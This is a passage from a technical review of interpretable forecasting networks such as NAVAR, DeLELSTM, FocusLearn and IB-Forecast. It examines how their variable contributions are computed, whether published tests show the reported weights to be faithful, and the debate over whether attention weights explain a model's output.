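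If collinear tests fall into different groups, the penalty forces a choice between them, but not necessarily the better one. And because the loss rewards concentrated weights, a user can't take the concentration as a finding about patients. OmniTFT has another penalty, ten times as strong, that makes the attention to the last three time steps follow changes in the decoder's state. If attention shifts when a patient's condition changes, that is therefore partly a result of this penalty. Xu and colleagues report much lower errors than an unmodified TFT, but for all of their changes together.

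A model builder would have to define the groups by correlation to remove the ambiguity between near-copies, for example by giving the three rainfall series one vector and one weight, much like a shared row in IMV-LSTM.

Xu and colleagues warn that attention weights indicate what the model attends to first, not what causes an outcome. They computed SHAP values on the trained network to measure the direction and size of each input's effect on the forecast. The enzyme creatine kinase lowered the heart rate forecast for many patients and raised it for others. Selection weights cannot show this difference because they have no sign.

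## Making the forecast a linear or additive function of the variables

Attention weights have no sign or unit because nonlinear layers lie between them and the forecast. Other designs restrict those layers so that the forecast is a sum of terms, each in the forecast's unit. Users can learn different things from a term depending on whether it belongs to an hour, a variable or neither.

### An exact split over time steps

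Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, removed the nonlinear functions from the recurrent step altogether. Their network reads text one character at a time. Each character $x$ has its own matrix $W_x$ and its own vector $b_x$, and one step is

$$h_t = W_{x_t} h_{t-1} + b_{x_t} .$$

An affine function multiplies and then adds a constant. In this network, the input determines which affine function the network applies. The last layer, $l_t = W_{ro} h_t + b_{ro}$, is also affine. It gives a score for each possible next character, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

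Substituting each step into the next gives the split. The second hidden state is $h_2 = W_{x_2} W_{x_1} h_0 + W_{x_2} b_{x_1} + b_{x_2}$, which already has one term for the initial state and one for each character. After $t$ steps, with $b_{x_0}$ standing for $h_0$,

$$l_t = b_{ro} + \sum_{s=0}^{t} \kappa_s, \qquad \kappa_s = W_{ro}\, W_{x_t} W_{x_{t-1}} \cdots W_{x_{s+1}}\, b_{x_s} .$$

The term $\kappa_s$ is the contribution of the character at step $s$ after the matrices of all later characters have transformed it. It does not depend on earlier characters, whereas in an LSTM a character's effect depends on the network's state when the character arrives. Foerster and colleagues used these terms to show why their network predicted n after "annual reve", as in "revenue". Without the terms from "annual", r had the highest score, as in "reverse".

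Suppose a pollution network's memory is a single number in µg/m³ and each hour is either calm or windy. In a calm hour, the network keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10. In a windy hour, it keeps 40% and adds 2. Starting from zero, the memory is 10 after one calm hour, 19 after a second and 9.6 after a windy third. The three hours contribute 3.6, 4 and 2 to the final value, which add up to 9.6.

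The windy third hour's contribution is +2, yet the wind lowered the forecast by 17.5. Had that hour been calm, the forecast would have been 27.1, with contributions of 8.1, 9 and 10 from the three hours. Of the drop, 8 is in the third hour's own term and 9.5 is in the terms of the two earlier hours. RETAIN's contributions have the same limitation.

Most of this network's performance comes from switching matrices. On Wikipedia text, a version with one fixed matrix needed 3.1 bits per character (lower is better), while the switched network needed 1.58, about the same as an LSTM with as many parameters. *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) similarly finds that linear recurrent networks fail to learn tasks that require tracking a changing state unless the matrix depends on the input. How it should depend on the input remains an open question, and some researchers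 let a neural network compute the matrix.

### Why measurements are harder than characters

The text had 27 different characters, so 27 matrices were enough. When Foerster and colleagues used pairs of characters as symbols, they needed 729 matrices. With 1.3 million parameters, that left only about 41 hidden units, compared with 216 for single characters, and an LSTM of the same size did better.

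The problem is worse for weather readings. Dividing each of the eight Beijing series into five levels gives $5^8 = 390{,}625$ combinations, about nine times the number of hours in the dataset, so most matrices would receive no training.

The obvious alternative is to blend a few matrices. *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling* (2016) gives the formula for an older design, the tensor RNN, which has one matrix per input dimension:

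$$W(x_t) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} x_t^n\, W^{(n)} .$$

If the input is a character, coded as a single 1 among zeros, the sum selects one matrix. *Multiplicative Models for Recurrent Language Modeling* (2019) points out that the sum mixes all the matrices when the input is a list of measurements.

If the readings are standardised, this formula makes $W(x_t)$ zero in any hour when all eight variables are at their means, and the network loses all memory of earlier hours. Adding a constant matrix solves this, but extreme readings remain a problem. A wind reading of 3 makes wind's matrix three times as large, and five such hours in a row could multiply the memory by 243. An LSTM's hyperbolic tangent would prevent this growth, but the forecast could then no longer be split exactly into each variable's contribution. Foerster and colleagues left continuous inputs to future work and suggested either factorised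 matrices or a second network that generates the weights.

The substitution works for any $W(x_t)$ and $b(x_t)$, so the forecast can be split over hours even when the inputs aren't discrete. If $b(x_t)$ is also a weighted sum of the readings, each hour's term divides exactly among the variables. But the coefficients depend on every variable's later readings, so the indirect effects are again not assigned to any variable.

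A builder could limit this by switching only on a variable that is already categorical. In the Beijing data that would be wind direction, and the other seven series would enter through the added vector. Temperature could then affect the forecast only through its own terms, and all the indirect effects would belong to wind direction. This variant is untested, and it allows interactions only with wind direction.

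### One function per variable

Bussmann, Nys and Latré (2020), in *Neural Additive Vector Autoregression Models for Causal Discovery in Time Series*, put the sum over variables instead of hours. Their model, NAVAR, forecasts a series as

$$\hat y_{T+1} = \beta + \sum_{n=1}^{N} c^n, \qquad c^n = f_n(x_1^n, \dots, x_T^n),$$

where each $f_n$ is a neural network that reads the history of one variable. The contribution $c^n$ has a sign and the unit of the forecast. If the wind record changes and everything else stays the same, the forecast changes by exactly the change in wind's contribution. Neither RETAIN nor the switched network can guarantee this.

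The functions $f_n$ can be feedforward networks or LSTMs. In the LSTM version, each variable has its own LSTM that reads its series one step at a time, so the network doesn't grow when the history gets longer. Its memory is the same as IMV-Tensor's, but for Beijing NAVAR would add eight contributions instead of averaging eight forecasts of the whole target. With ten units per variable, the sum needs only 81 parameters beyond those in the memory.

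NAVAR can therefore learn a target equal to $x_1 + x_2$ without error, which IMV-LSTM's mixture training cannot do.

Bussmann and colleagues built NAVAR to find which series Granger-cause which others. One series Granger-causes another if adding its past to the pasts of all the other series improves the forecast of that second series. A variable's score is the standard deviation of its contributions over time. If wind contributes −12, 0 and 12 µg/m³ equally often, its score is 9.8 µg/m³. Unlike IMV-LSTM's importance vector, the score has a unit, but it makes rare events look unimportant. If snow lowers the forecast by 30 µg/m³ in 1% of hours and contributes nothing otherwise, its score is only about 3 µg/m³.

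The tests used simulated and real systems with known links, so they measure the accuracy of the explanations, not of the forecasts. The recurrent version did best or nearly best on simulated gene data. On simulated nonlinear systems with 20 variables and only 300 time steps, it found the links less reliably than the feedforward version (an AUC of 0.81 against 0.89), perhaps because 300 steps are too few to train 20 LSTMs.

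### Reading the contributions

The contributions are exact, but three features of the training affect how to read them.

The first is the zero point. Adding 5 to every wind contribution and subtracting 5 from $\beta$ leaves all forecasts unchanged, so the data alone can't determine whether a contribution is +3 or −2. NAVAR's training loss happens to settle this. For one target, it is

$$(\hat y - y)^2 + \lambda \sum_n |c^n|$$

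plus a penalty on large network weights. Since the loss doesn't penalise $\beta$, training moves each variable's contributions until their median is about zero. A builder who prefers the mean as the reference point can subtract each variable's average contribution after training and add it to $\beta$.

The same penalty also shrinks the contributions. If the variables are independent, each contribution moves towards zero by about $\lambda/2$ standard deviations of the target, and those smaller than this become zero. The largest $\lambda$ that Bussmann and colleagues chose for the recurrent version was 0.35, which shrinks contributions by about 0.18 standard deviations. This helps identify which links exist, but a pollution service that publishes the size of the wind's effect should probably retrain with a smaller penalty, or none, after selecting the variables.

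Correlated variables are the hardest problem. If dew point and air pressure carry the same information, and it lowers the forecast by 12 µg/m³ in a given hour, the network can assign all −12 to one of them or −6 to each. The penalty is 12$\lambda$ in both cases. It rules out a split such as +18 and −30, which has four times the penalty, but doesn't favor one sensible split over another. Correlation also means that dropping a variable's term from the sum isn't the same as training without the variable, although Bussmann and colleagues use it as a shortcut. A retrained network could recover much of the dew-point information from pressure.

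### What a sum leaves out

NAVAR cannot represent interactions between variables. Suppose the target is the product of two independent standard normal variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The average of $x_1 x_2$ is zero for any fixed value of either variable, so the best additive forecast is always zero, with a mean squared error of 1. Both variables get a score of zero even though together they determine the target.

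Most real interactions are milder. If the target is $(2 + x_1)(2 + x_2) = 4 + 2x_1 + 2x_2 + x_1x_2$, an additive model captures everything except the last term, which accounts for one ninth of the variance. The contributions are averages, so $2x_1$ is the effect of $x_1$ when $x_2$ is at its mean, and the true effect on a particular day may be much larger or smaller. When variables multiply each other and the target is positive, forecasting the target's logarithm can help, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Each contribution then becomes a percentage change instead of an amount in µg/m³.

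NAVAR can model interactions between lags of the same variable, but not between different variables. Bussmann and colleagues simulated a series $Y_t = X_{t-2} \cdot X_{t-4}$ plus noise, and their model learned it because both factors come from the same variable. They justify the design by arguing that real series often depend on their own lags in complicated ways, while the effects of different series roughly add up. The second assumption is doubtful for Beijing, where damp air and weak wind probably have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

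Because NAVAR mixes the lags, it gives no contribution for a single hour. *Neural Additive Models for Nowcasting* (Jo and Kim, 2022) gives each variable at each time step its own function. Its network isn't recurrent. On the Beijing window it would have 80 functions and an exact contribution for every reading, but it couldn't learn the product of two lags. With seven series and eight time steps, it had 193,000 parameters, or 24,000 when the time steps shared functions. Jo and Kim also trained the network 1,000 times on artificial data and plotted all the learned curves together, a good way to see which contributions are stable.

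The loss of accuracy comes from restricting the inputs, not from dividing the memory. In *ParaRNN*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) split the hidden state of a simple recurrent network into small blocks that run in parallel, and the full state is the sum of the blocks' parts. They prove that, after a change of coordinates, blocks of two units can approximate practically any matrix of recurrent weights as closely as desired. But every block reads all the input variables, so the terms of the sum describe patterns over time, such as a steady decay or a damped wave, rather than the contribution of a single variable such as wind. To show contributions by variable, a builder has to restrict what each block reads, which excludes interactions between variables.

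### DeLELSTM: fitting a shared memory with separate ones

DeLELSTM, by Wang and colleagues, tries to keep the interactions and still obtain a sum over variables. It runs an ordinary LSTM beside a partitioned one, with $M$ units in the ordinary hidden state $H_t$ and $M$ in each variable's row $h_t^n$. At every hour, a linear regression expresses the ordinary state in terms of the rows. One hour runs as follows:

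1. The ordinary LSTM reads all variables and computes $H_t$.
2. The partitioned LSTM computes the rows $h_t^n$ and their changes since the previous hour, $\Delta h_t^n = h_t^n - h_{t-1}^n$.
3. Least squares finds the coefficients $\alpha_t^n$ and $\beta_t^n$ that minimise
$$\Bigl\| H_t - \sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl(\alpha_t^n h_{t-1}^n + \beta_t^n \Delta h_t^n\bigr) \Bigr\|^2 .$$
4. The fitted state $\hat H_t$, which is the sum inside the norm, replaces $H_t$, and a small feedforward network turns it into the forecast for the next hour.

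According to the text, the ordinary LSTM also continues from $\hat H_t$ at the next hour, but the pseudocode passes on $H_t$. Whatever the regression fails to fit doesn't reach the forecast directly, so the sum accounts for everything the last layers receive. This is an advantage over fitting a linear approximation to a finished model.

Wang and colleagues interpret $\alpha_t^n$ as the long-term effect of a variable and $\beta_t^n$ as its instantaneous effect. They take absolute values, normalise them at each hour to get $\tilde\alpha_t^n$ and $\tilde\beta_t^n$, and define

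$$\text{In}_t^n = \frac{\tilde\beta_t^n}{\tilde\alpha_t^n + \tilde\beta_t^n}, \qquad \text{Gl}^n = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sqrt{(\tilde\alpha_t^n)^2 + (\tilde\beta_t^n)^2} .$$

The first is the instantaneous share, and the long-term share is one minus this value. For example, normalised coefficients of 0.02 and 0.06 give an instantaneous share of 0.75. The second is the variable's importance over the whole sequence.

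The regression has $2N$ coefficients to fit the $M$ numbers in $H_t$, so the fit can be exact when $2N$ is at least $M$. The electricity data have 16 variables and therefore 32 coefficients, and the smallest hidden size that Wang and colleagues tried was 32. At that size, any 32 linearly independent vectors reproduce $H_t$ perfectly, whether they contain information about the variables or random numbers. DeLELSTM is then an ordinary LSTM whose hidden state has been rewritten as a combination of those vectors.

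Those coordinates can vary widely even when the fitted state and the forecast stay the same. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 1) and there are two rows. If the rows are (1, 0) for dew point and (1, 1) for wind, the coefficients are 2 and 1. If wind's row is (1, 0.1) instead, the coefficients are −7 and 10.

With a larger hidden state the fit is no longer automatic, but even random vectors fit part of it. On average they reproduce a share $2N/M$ of the squared length of $H_t$:

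| Data | Variables | Coefficients | $M=32$ | $M=64$ | $M=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 16 | 32 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Beijing PM2.5 | 8 | 16 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

A builder can repeat the regression with rows from a different day. If those rows fit the hidden state nearly as well as the correct ones, the coefficients provide little information about the variables.

The coefficients don't reflect the lengths of the vectors they multiply. For example, a long-term coefficient of 0.1 on a row of length 2 adds a vector of length 0.2, while an instantaneous coefficient of 0.9 on a change of length 0.05 adds one of length 0.045. The instantaneous share would be 0.9, although the long-term part is more than four times as large.

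This probably distorts the Beijing results. Wang and colleagues started each sequence at midnight and found that, after six in the morning, the instantaneous share of dew point, temperature, snow and rain was almost 99%. They suggest that human activity during the day overrides the long-term effects of weather. But the cumulated hours of snow and rain are zero most of the time, and when a row's input is the same every hour, its change $\Delta h_t^n$ shrinks towards zero after a few steps. Least squares then needs a very large coefficient to use that change in the fit. One would therefore expect a variable that has stopped changing to have a share near 99%, whatever time of day the sequence starts. Multiplying each coefficient by the length of its vector would correct for this.

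The change also includes the effect of forgetting. If the forget gate halves a unit in the wind row from 0.6 to 0.3, $\Delta h$ is −0.3 even though the new reading added nothing.

**A nonlinear network follows the sum.** The coefficients describe how the variables make up the hidden state, and the last network can ignore some directions of that state and amplify others. Wang and colleagues also discard the signs. Both problems have a simple remedy, which is to replace the last network with one weighted sum, $\hat y_{t+1} = b + u^\top \hat H_t$. Each variable would then have the contribution

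$$u^\top\bigl(\alpha_t^n h_{t-1}^n + \beta_t^n \Delta h_t^n\bigr),$$

in the unit of the forecast, and the contributions and $b$ would add up to the forecast. They would still share RETAIN's weakness, because the coefficients come from a hidden state that mixes all the variables. The cost in accuracy is an open question.

### FocusLearn: a recurrent network only during training

*FocusLearn* (Su, Kloukinas and d'Avila Garcez, 2023) uses a recurrent network to help train an additive model. An LSTM reads all the input features, and an attention layer over its hidden states produces one weight per feature. The ten features with the largest weights each get a small feedforward network, called a module, which reads that feature alone. The forecast is the sum of the modules' outputs. During training, each feature's attention weight also scales the first layer of its module, and the loss adds the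 modules' error to the error of a separate forecast made from the attention weights. After training, only the ten modules run.

The result is as easy to read as any additive model, because each module depends on one number and a plot can show its whole behaviour. Su and colleagues also shade the plots to show how much data there is for each part of the curve. In their model of Beijing's air, the contribution of sulphur dioxide to the PM2.5 forecast rises with its concentration, then drops suddenly above 320 µg/m³. The shading shows hardly any data above 100 µg/m³, so the drop is probably meaningless, which a table of attention weights would not have revealed.

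The selection step is less clear. Su's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Time Series Data with Interpretable Modular Neural Networks* (2025), states that each hidden state $H_i$ corresponds to one input feature $x_i$. That would be true if the memory were partitioned by feature, but the thesis gives the equations of an ordinary LSTM, in which every unit takes in every feature. An attention weight in position five therefore has no built-in connection to feature five. The tuned network for Beijing also had 64 hidden units and 16 features, so units and features don't match one to one.

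Training may link the weight in position five to feature five, because that weight scales the feature's module. Training can increase the weight if doing so reduces the module's error. A feature outside the top ten has no module, so the forecast error gives little direct evidence that it would have been useful. The arbitrary initial ranking may therefore influence the final one.

The selected features support this doubt. In a task that uses brain signals to detect whether a person's eyes are open, the network selected ten of 14 electrodes. Seven of the ten had almost no effect on the output, two had a minimal effect, and one accounted for nearly all of the effect. For Beijing, the network selected ozone, rain and the hour of the day, but their modules contributed almost nothing.

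Su found lower errors with the ten selected features than with all available ones on every dataset. Fewer modules can therefore be better, but only a comparison with ten random features would show that attention chooses well. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. For predicting rain in Australia, the 2023 paper reports that accuracy more than doubled with ten features instead of 21, while the thesis reports 85.2% with ten and 84.4% with 21.

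When forecasting, FocusLearn has no recurrent memory. Its ten inputs for Beijing are dew point, temperature, rain, wind direction, carbon monoxide, sulphur dioxide, ozone, hour, month and year. They don't include past PM2.5 or any other reading from an earlier hour, so the model can't detect whether pollution has been building up since the previous day unless one of the other pollutants reflects it.

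Such a model can use earlier readings only if they are supplied as additional features. Su did this with a hearing-aid dataset, using values from two consecutive days to predict use of the device on the third. Each day's value has its own module, so the model can add the effects of the two days but can't learn that a fall from one day to the next matters more when use was high on the first. The ten-hour Beijing window would produce 80 candidate features, and ten modules could cover either one variable at all ten hours or several variables at only some of them.

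## Testing whether the reported weights match what drives the forecast

The contributions in an additive model such as NAVAR are exact by construction, so they don't need testing. IMV-LSTM, RETAIN, the dual-stage network (DUAL in the comparisons below), the TFT and DeLELSTM have no such guarantee, because one variable can change another's weight, or later layers can discard the information a weight lets through. Only experiments can show whether their reported weights are faithful, meaning that they match what drives the model's output.

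A faithful explanation shows what drives the network's forecast, which may differ from what drives the outcome in the real world. If a network forecasts Beijing's pollution from air pressure alone, a faithful explanation gives all the weight to pressure, even if wind is what clears the air. Several of the published tests check whether an explanation is plausible or useful rather than faithful, and a network with unfaithful weights can pass them.

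### Retraining on the top-ranked half

The simplest test is the one that Guo and colleagues used for pruning, which retrains a network on the half of the variables that it ranks highest and compares the errors. They ran it on four networks. For the two versions of IMV-LSTM they also tried the half of the variables that correlates most strongly with the target. The cells give the RMSE with all variables, with the network's own top half and, where available, with the half chosen by correlation:

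| Network | Beijing PM2.5 | Solar plant | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMV-Tensor | 24.29 / 24.12 / 24.84 | 156.32 / 157.64 / 161.98 | 0.009 / 0.007 / 0.013 |
| IMV-Full | 24.47 / 24.32 / 25.14 | 157.32 / 162.14 / 165.04 | 0.015 / 0.015 / 0.016 |
| DUAL | 25.31 / 25.09 | 163.29 / 171.30 | 0.019 / 0.026 |
| RETAIN | 31.12 / 49.25 | 250.69 / 226.38 | 0.048 / 0.060 |

IMV-Tensor lost at most 0.8% of its accuracy when it used only half of the input variables, and selecting that half by the model's own ranking worked better than selecting it by correlation. This is a good result for someone who wants to use fewer instruments.

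A small change in error after retraining on the top-ranked half of the variables isn't evidence that the reported weights are faithful, because the retrained network is a different network. Suppose the original relied entirely on dew point, but its weights ranked pressure high and dew point low. A network retrained without dew point could learn the same information from pressure, so the error would hardly change and the wrong ranking would pass the test. A faithful ranking can also fail. If three near-copies of the same rainfall series rank highest, they leave less room in the top half for other useful variables, and the error may rise.

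The test also lacks a comparison with random halves of the variables. The Beijing data has eight variables, which give only 70 possible sets of four, so one could train on each set and see how the accuracy of the network's selected set ranks.

The most important choice of input is whether to include the target's own history. For Beijing, Guo and colleagues name wind speed, pressure, snow and rain as highly ranked. If those four had been the whole top half, the retrained network would have had no past pollution readings, and its RMSE of 24 µg/m³ would be hard to believe, since the hourly readings have a standard deviation of about 92. Past pollution was therefore probably among the inputs, either because it ranked fourth or better or because the experiment always kept it. It is unclear from the paper which.

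In the room-temperature data, the published ranking puts past temperature fifth of 17 variables, with an importance of 0.0165. The variables just below the halfway point have an importance of about 0.016. Past temperature, the most useful input for a forecast one minute ahead, is therefore in the top half by about 0.0005, a margin that another training run could easily reverse.

Wang and colleagues ran a variant of this test on electricity consumption data. They took the top half of the variables as ranked by each of four interpretable networks and trained an ordinary LSTM on each selection, so that only the selection differed. The RMSE was 1.677 with DeLELSTM's selection, 1.686 with IMV-Tensor's, 1.695 with RETAIN's and 5.332 with IMV-Full's. The differences between the three lowest figures are smaller than the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 0.020 to 0.027. Wang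 and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the variables chosen by their own model, DeLELSTM, perform better.

IMV-Full's selection did clearly worse, perhaps because it left out past consumption. But an ordinary LSTM on all 16 variables had an RMSE of 5.10 with a standard deviation of 6.37, so some of its runs must have failed badly. Because the LSTM used to test the selections is this unstable, one high error is weak evidence about IMV-Full's weights.

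### Agreement with experts and with Granger tests

Many papers check their rankings against what is known about the subject. Guo and Lin did this for Beijing and also tested the variables for Granger causality. The variables that passed, dew point, wind speed and pressure, were also the three their network ranked highest.

A Granger test fits a separate model to the data and does not examine the network. The network can ignore a variable that passes the test or use one that fails it. The test also only sorts variables into causal and not causal, so it cannot confirm that the weights should be 0.38 for dew point and 0.073 for pressure.

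The comparison was also unfair to RETAIN. RETAIN's contributions have signs, and Guo and Lin sorted them from most positive to most negative, so temperature (−1.80) and dew point (−1.24) came last. Sorted by absolute value, RETAIN's top three weather variables are temperature, dew point and pressure. These are also the top three for DUAL and for cLSTM, a network that drops variables by setting their weights to zero. The network proposed in the paper differs from these three by ranking wind speed above temperature.

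Domain knowledge is an even weaker check. The DeLELSTM paper supports its ranking with the same 2015 study of Beijing's air, by Liang and colleagues, as the two earlier papers, yet all three rankings differ:

| Network | Variables ranked highly for Beijing |
|---|---|
| Multi-variable LSTM (2018) | dew point, wind speed, pressure |
| IMV-LSTM (2019) | wind speed, pressure, snow, rain |
| DeLELSTM (2023) | wind speed, past PM2.5, dew point, temperature |

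Together, the lists contain every variable in the dataset except wind direction. Almost any weather variable has some plausible connection to smog, so this kind of check can hardly fail. The check would be more informative if the researchers wrote down the expected ranking before training, including the variables that should come last.

### Data with a known answer

With artificial data, it is known which variables matter. Guo and Lin generated ten input series and a target that depended on its own past and on variables 2 and 3. Their network ranked those two variables first, with an importance of 0.18 each, but gave 0.17 to variable 8, which had no effect on the target. The eight irrelevant variables received 0.63 in total, and the target's own past received only 0.01. The network therefore ranked the right two variables first, but its weights were badly wrong. Leaks through the network's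 shared gates may be the cause.

The other networks did worse. DUAL gave all ten variables importances between 0.09 and 0.12, and cLSTM selected variable 3 but missed variable 2. Guo and Lin trained each network ten times but report the importances without their spread across runs, so it is unclear whether a 0.01 lead over an irrelevant variable would appear again in another run.

Hertel and colleagues built a more realistic test based on electricity load. Each of their 120,000 examples covers two weeks of hourly values, and a model forecasts the second week's load from the first. The load combines a daily curve that flattens at weekends and on holidays, a small seasonal term, and a multiplier that scales the whole curve. The inputs also include two series of pure noise.

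To get the true importances, Hertel and colleagues applied SHAP to the program that generated the data instead of to a trained model. For each subset of inputs, they replaced the other inputs 1,000 times and averaged the resulting loads, then computed each input's contribution from these averages. The replacements preserve the links between inputs. For example, the hour of the day can be inferred from when the weekday changes, so the procedure doesn't vary the hour while the weekday is known.

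Neither of the TFT's two sets of importances resembled the true ones, and the TFT also gave weight to the noise series. Its forecast error on these data equalled that of the most accurate model in the comparison, so poor learning does not explain the mismatch.

The mismatch may arise because the weights misdescribe what the TFT does, or because the TFT found a different route to the same forecasts, such as inferring the hour from last week's load curve. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that their ground truth is meant to be true to the data, not necessarily to a particular model. The noise series are better evidence against the weights, since no accurate forecast depends on noise. However, a softmax cannot output exactly zero, so some weight on noise was unavoidable, and how misleading it is has to be judged by its size relative to the weights on useful inputs.

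### Deleting inputs from the trained model

A deletion test examines the trained network itself. It removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the forecast moves. Researchers use two complementary measures, which DeYoung and colleagues (2020) popularised in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models. *Comprehensiveness* is the shift in the forecast after deleting the top $k$ inputs, and *sufficiency* is the shift after deleting everything else. With $x$ for all the inputs, $S$ for the top $k$, $f(\varnothing)$ for the forecast when every input is missing and $d$ for the distance between two forecasts,

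$$
\text{comp} = \frac{d\bigl(f(x),\, f(x \setminus S)\bigr)}{d\bigl(f(x),\, f(\varnothing)\bigr)}, \qquad
\text{suff} = \frac{d\bigl(f(x),\, f(S)\bigr)}{d\bigl(f(x),\, f(\varnothing)\bigr)} .
$$

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. The name "sufficiency" is therefore misleading, since a value of zero means that the chosen inputs suffice completely. The score is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency.

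Suppose a network forecasts 90 µg/m³ for the next hour, and 50 when every input has a typical value, a difference of 40. One explanation ranks past pollution and wind highest. Removing them changes the forecast to 58, a shift of 32, so the comprehensiveness is 32/40 = 0.80. Keeping only those two gives 84, a shift of 6, so the sufficiency is 6/40 = 0.15. The score is the comprehensiveness minus the sufficiency, or 0.65. Another explanation ranks snow and rain highest. Removing them gives 88 and keeping only them gives 52, so its score is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90.

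Both measures can exceed 1. If pollution adds 60 and wind subtracts 20, deleting pollution alone shifts the forecast by 60, so the comprehensiveness is 60/40 = 1.5. If keeping only the top-ranked inputs gave a forecast of 10, the sufficiency would be 80/40 = 2, meaning the forecast would be further from the original than if the network had received no inputs.

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, applied this test to four forecasters that explain themselves. They used 96 past steps to forecast the next 96, on 1,024 test windows per dataset. ETTh1 and ETTm1 record the oil temperature and six load measurements of electricity transformers, hourly and every 15 minutes. Weather holds 21 measurements from a station in Jena, Germany. DLinear is a linear model, PatchDecomp splits its forecast into exact contributions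 from short stretches of the past, and IB-Forecast is their own network. These are the scores:

| Forecaster | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| DLinear | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| PatchDecomp | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.41 |
| TFT | −1.48 | −0.35 | 0.42 |

The TFT's sufficiency on ETTh1 was 2.28, so keeping only its top-ranked inputs moved the forecast more than twice as far from the original as keeping none.

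### How IB-Forecast works

IB-Forecast decides which parts of the past it may use, and the rest cannot enter the final calculation. It isn't a recurrent network. One forecast runs as follows:

1. The network subtracts each series' own mean over the window and divides by its standard deviation. It then subtracts a learned daily profile, which leaves only the deviations from the usual pattern.
2. It cuts each series into patches of 12 steps. Seven series of 96 steps give 56 patches.
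3. A small Transformer scores each patch, and a gate either keeps the patch or replaces its deviations with zeros. On ETTh1, about 14% of the patches stayed open, or eight of 56.
4. A simple network forecasts the future deviations from the open patches. Adding the daily profile and restoring the scale and mean gives the final forecast.

Training minimizes the forecast error plus a penalty for any gap between the average gate probability and a target the user sets, here 20%. The gates must close completely, because when Zheng and colleagues let them take values between 0 and 1, part of every patch leaked through and the score on ETTh1 fell from 0.96 to 0.62. The TFT's softmax weights leak in the same way, since they are never zero.

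The guarantee has limits. The window's mean and standard deviation depend on all 96 readings, including those in closed patches, and Zheng and colleagues treat these statistics as disclosed background. The gate scores also depend on closed patches, because the Transformer compares patches with one another. A reading in a closed patch can therefore affect the forecast by opening or closing another patch. RETAIN's formula also leaves out this indirect effect.

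A larger problem is that the mask would not show what wind contributed. The network in step 4 forecasts each series from that series' own open patches alone, so wind could influence a pollution forecast only by changing which pollution patches open. The mask shows only which stretches of past pollution the network used.

### Does the test favour IB-Forecast?

IB-Forecast's high scores mostly confirm that the architecture works as designed, which is useful to know but is not a finding about the data. Zheng and colleagues set $k$ for each window to the number of patches that IB-Forecast's own mask opened, and they delete a patch by resetting it to the usual daily pattern, which is exactly what a closed gate does in IB-Forecast. Keeping only the open patches therefore leaves the input to step 4 unchanged, so the sufficiency would be zero if the gates stayed as they were. The reported values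 of 0.07 to 0.13 presumably arise because the gates change in response to the altered window.

The score rewards concentration as well as faithfulness. Suppose 100 inputs each contribute 0.4 µg/m³ to a shift of 40. Deleting any 20 moves the forecast by 8, and keeping only those 20 leaves it off by 32, so the score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 even if the reported contributions are exactly right. DLinear's attribution is exact, but it scored only 0.39 on ETTh1 because the influence of its inputs is spread over the whole window.

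The test also put the TFT at a disadvantage in other ways. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented its core without the inputs for static and future information, and added a normalisation step. They multiplied the attention weight of each time step by the selection weight of each variable, whereas Lim and colleagues had reported the two separately. For networks without a learned daily pattern, the test deletes readings by replacing them with the window's mean. A window with 86% of its readings replaced this way is very unlike the training data, and a network may respond to it erratically.

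On ETTh1, the TFT scored worse than the random ranking in the same comparison, which scored −0.68. This doesn't show that the TFT is worse than chance, because the random rankings were of IB-Forecast's inputs, and Zheng and colleagues don't report a baseline that randomly ranks the TFT's own inputs. Even so, spread-out influence alone cannot explain a sufficiency of 2.28, because sufficiency could not exceed 1 if all contributions had the same sign and simply added up.

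Zheng and colleagues also ran a test without deleting any data. They generated four series in which short planted events determined the future, then measured how often an explanation ranked a planted reading above an ordinary one. Random ranking would score 0.5. With a simple pulse as the event, the TFT scored 0.55 and IB-Forecast 0.91. With a ramp, they scored 0.52 and 0.69. The generated data consist of a level, a scale, a daily cycle and deviations, which are the parts IB-Forecast assumes, so its lead again comes partly from the test's design. The TFT's near-chance result is harder to dismiss because PatchDecomp, which doesn't make those assumptions either, scored 0.90 on the pulse.

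In a third version, each pulse had a noisy copy elsewhere in the same series. With a penalty weight of 0.1 on open gates, IB-Forecast ignored the copy and scored 0.88. With a weight of 0.02, the score fell to between 0.09 and 0.36, which means that the network relied more on the copy than on the real event. The models that Zheng and colleagues trained on ETTh1, ETTm1 and Weather also use 0.02, although some of their other settings differ. Their masks may therefore accurately show that the network relies on a poor substitute for the real cause.

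### The attention dispute

The case against reading attention weights as explanations began with research on text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent networks with attention on classification and question answering. The weights correlated only weakly with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output when the word was left out. Shuffling the weights often changed the output little. Jain and Wallace could also construct very different weights that gave almost the same prediction.

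Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero from the largest downwards until the network's decision changed. They often had to remove a large share of the weights, and usually had to remove fewer when they used gradients to choose the order. They concluded that attention weights are a noisy indicator of importance.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each prediction, while a real network has to produce its weights from its inputs with one set of parameters. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one wrong, and proposed better tests, such as comparing the network with one whose weights are all equal and measuring how much the weights vary between random seeds. On some datasets equal weights did as well, so the attention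 weights could not explain the network's performance there. On others, the learned weights helped a simpler network without recurrence more than the artificially constructed weights did, so the learned weights carried information about the task.

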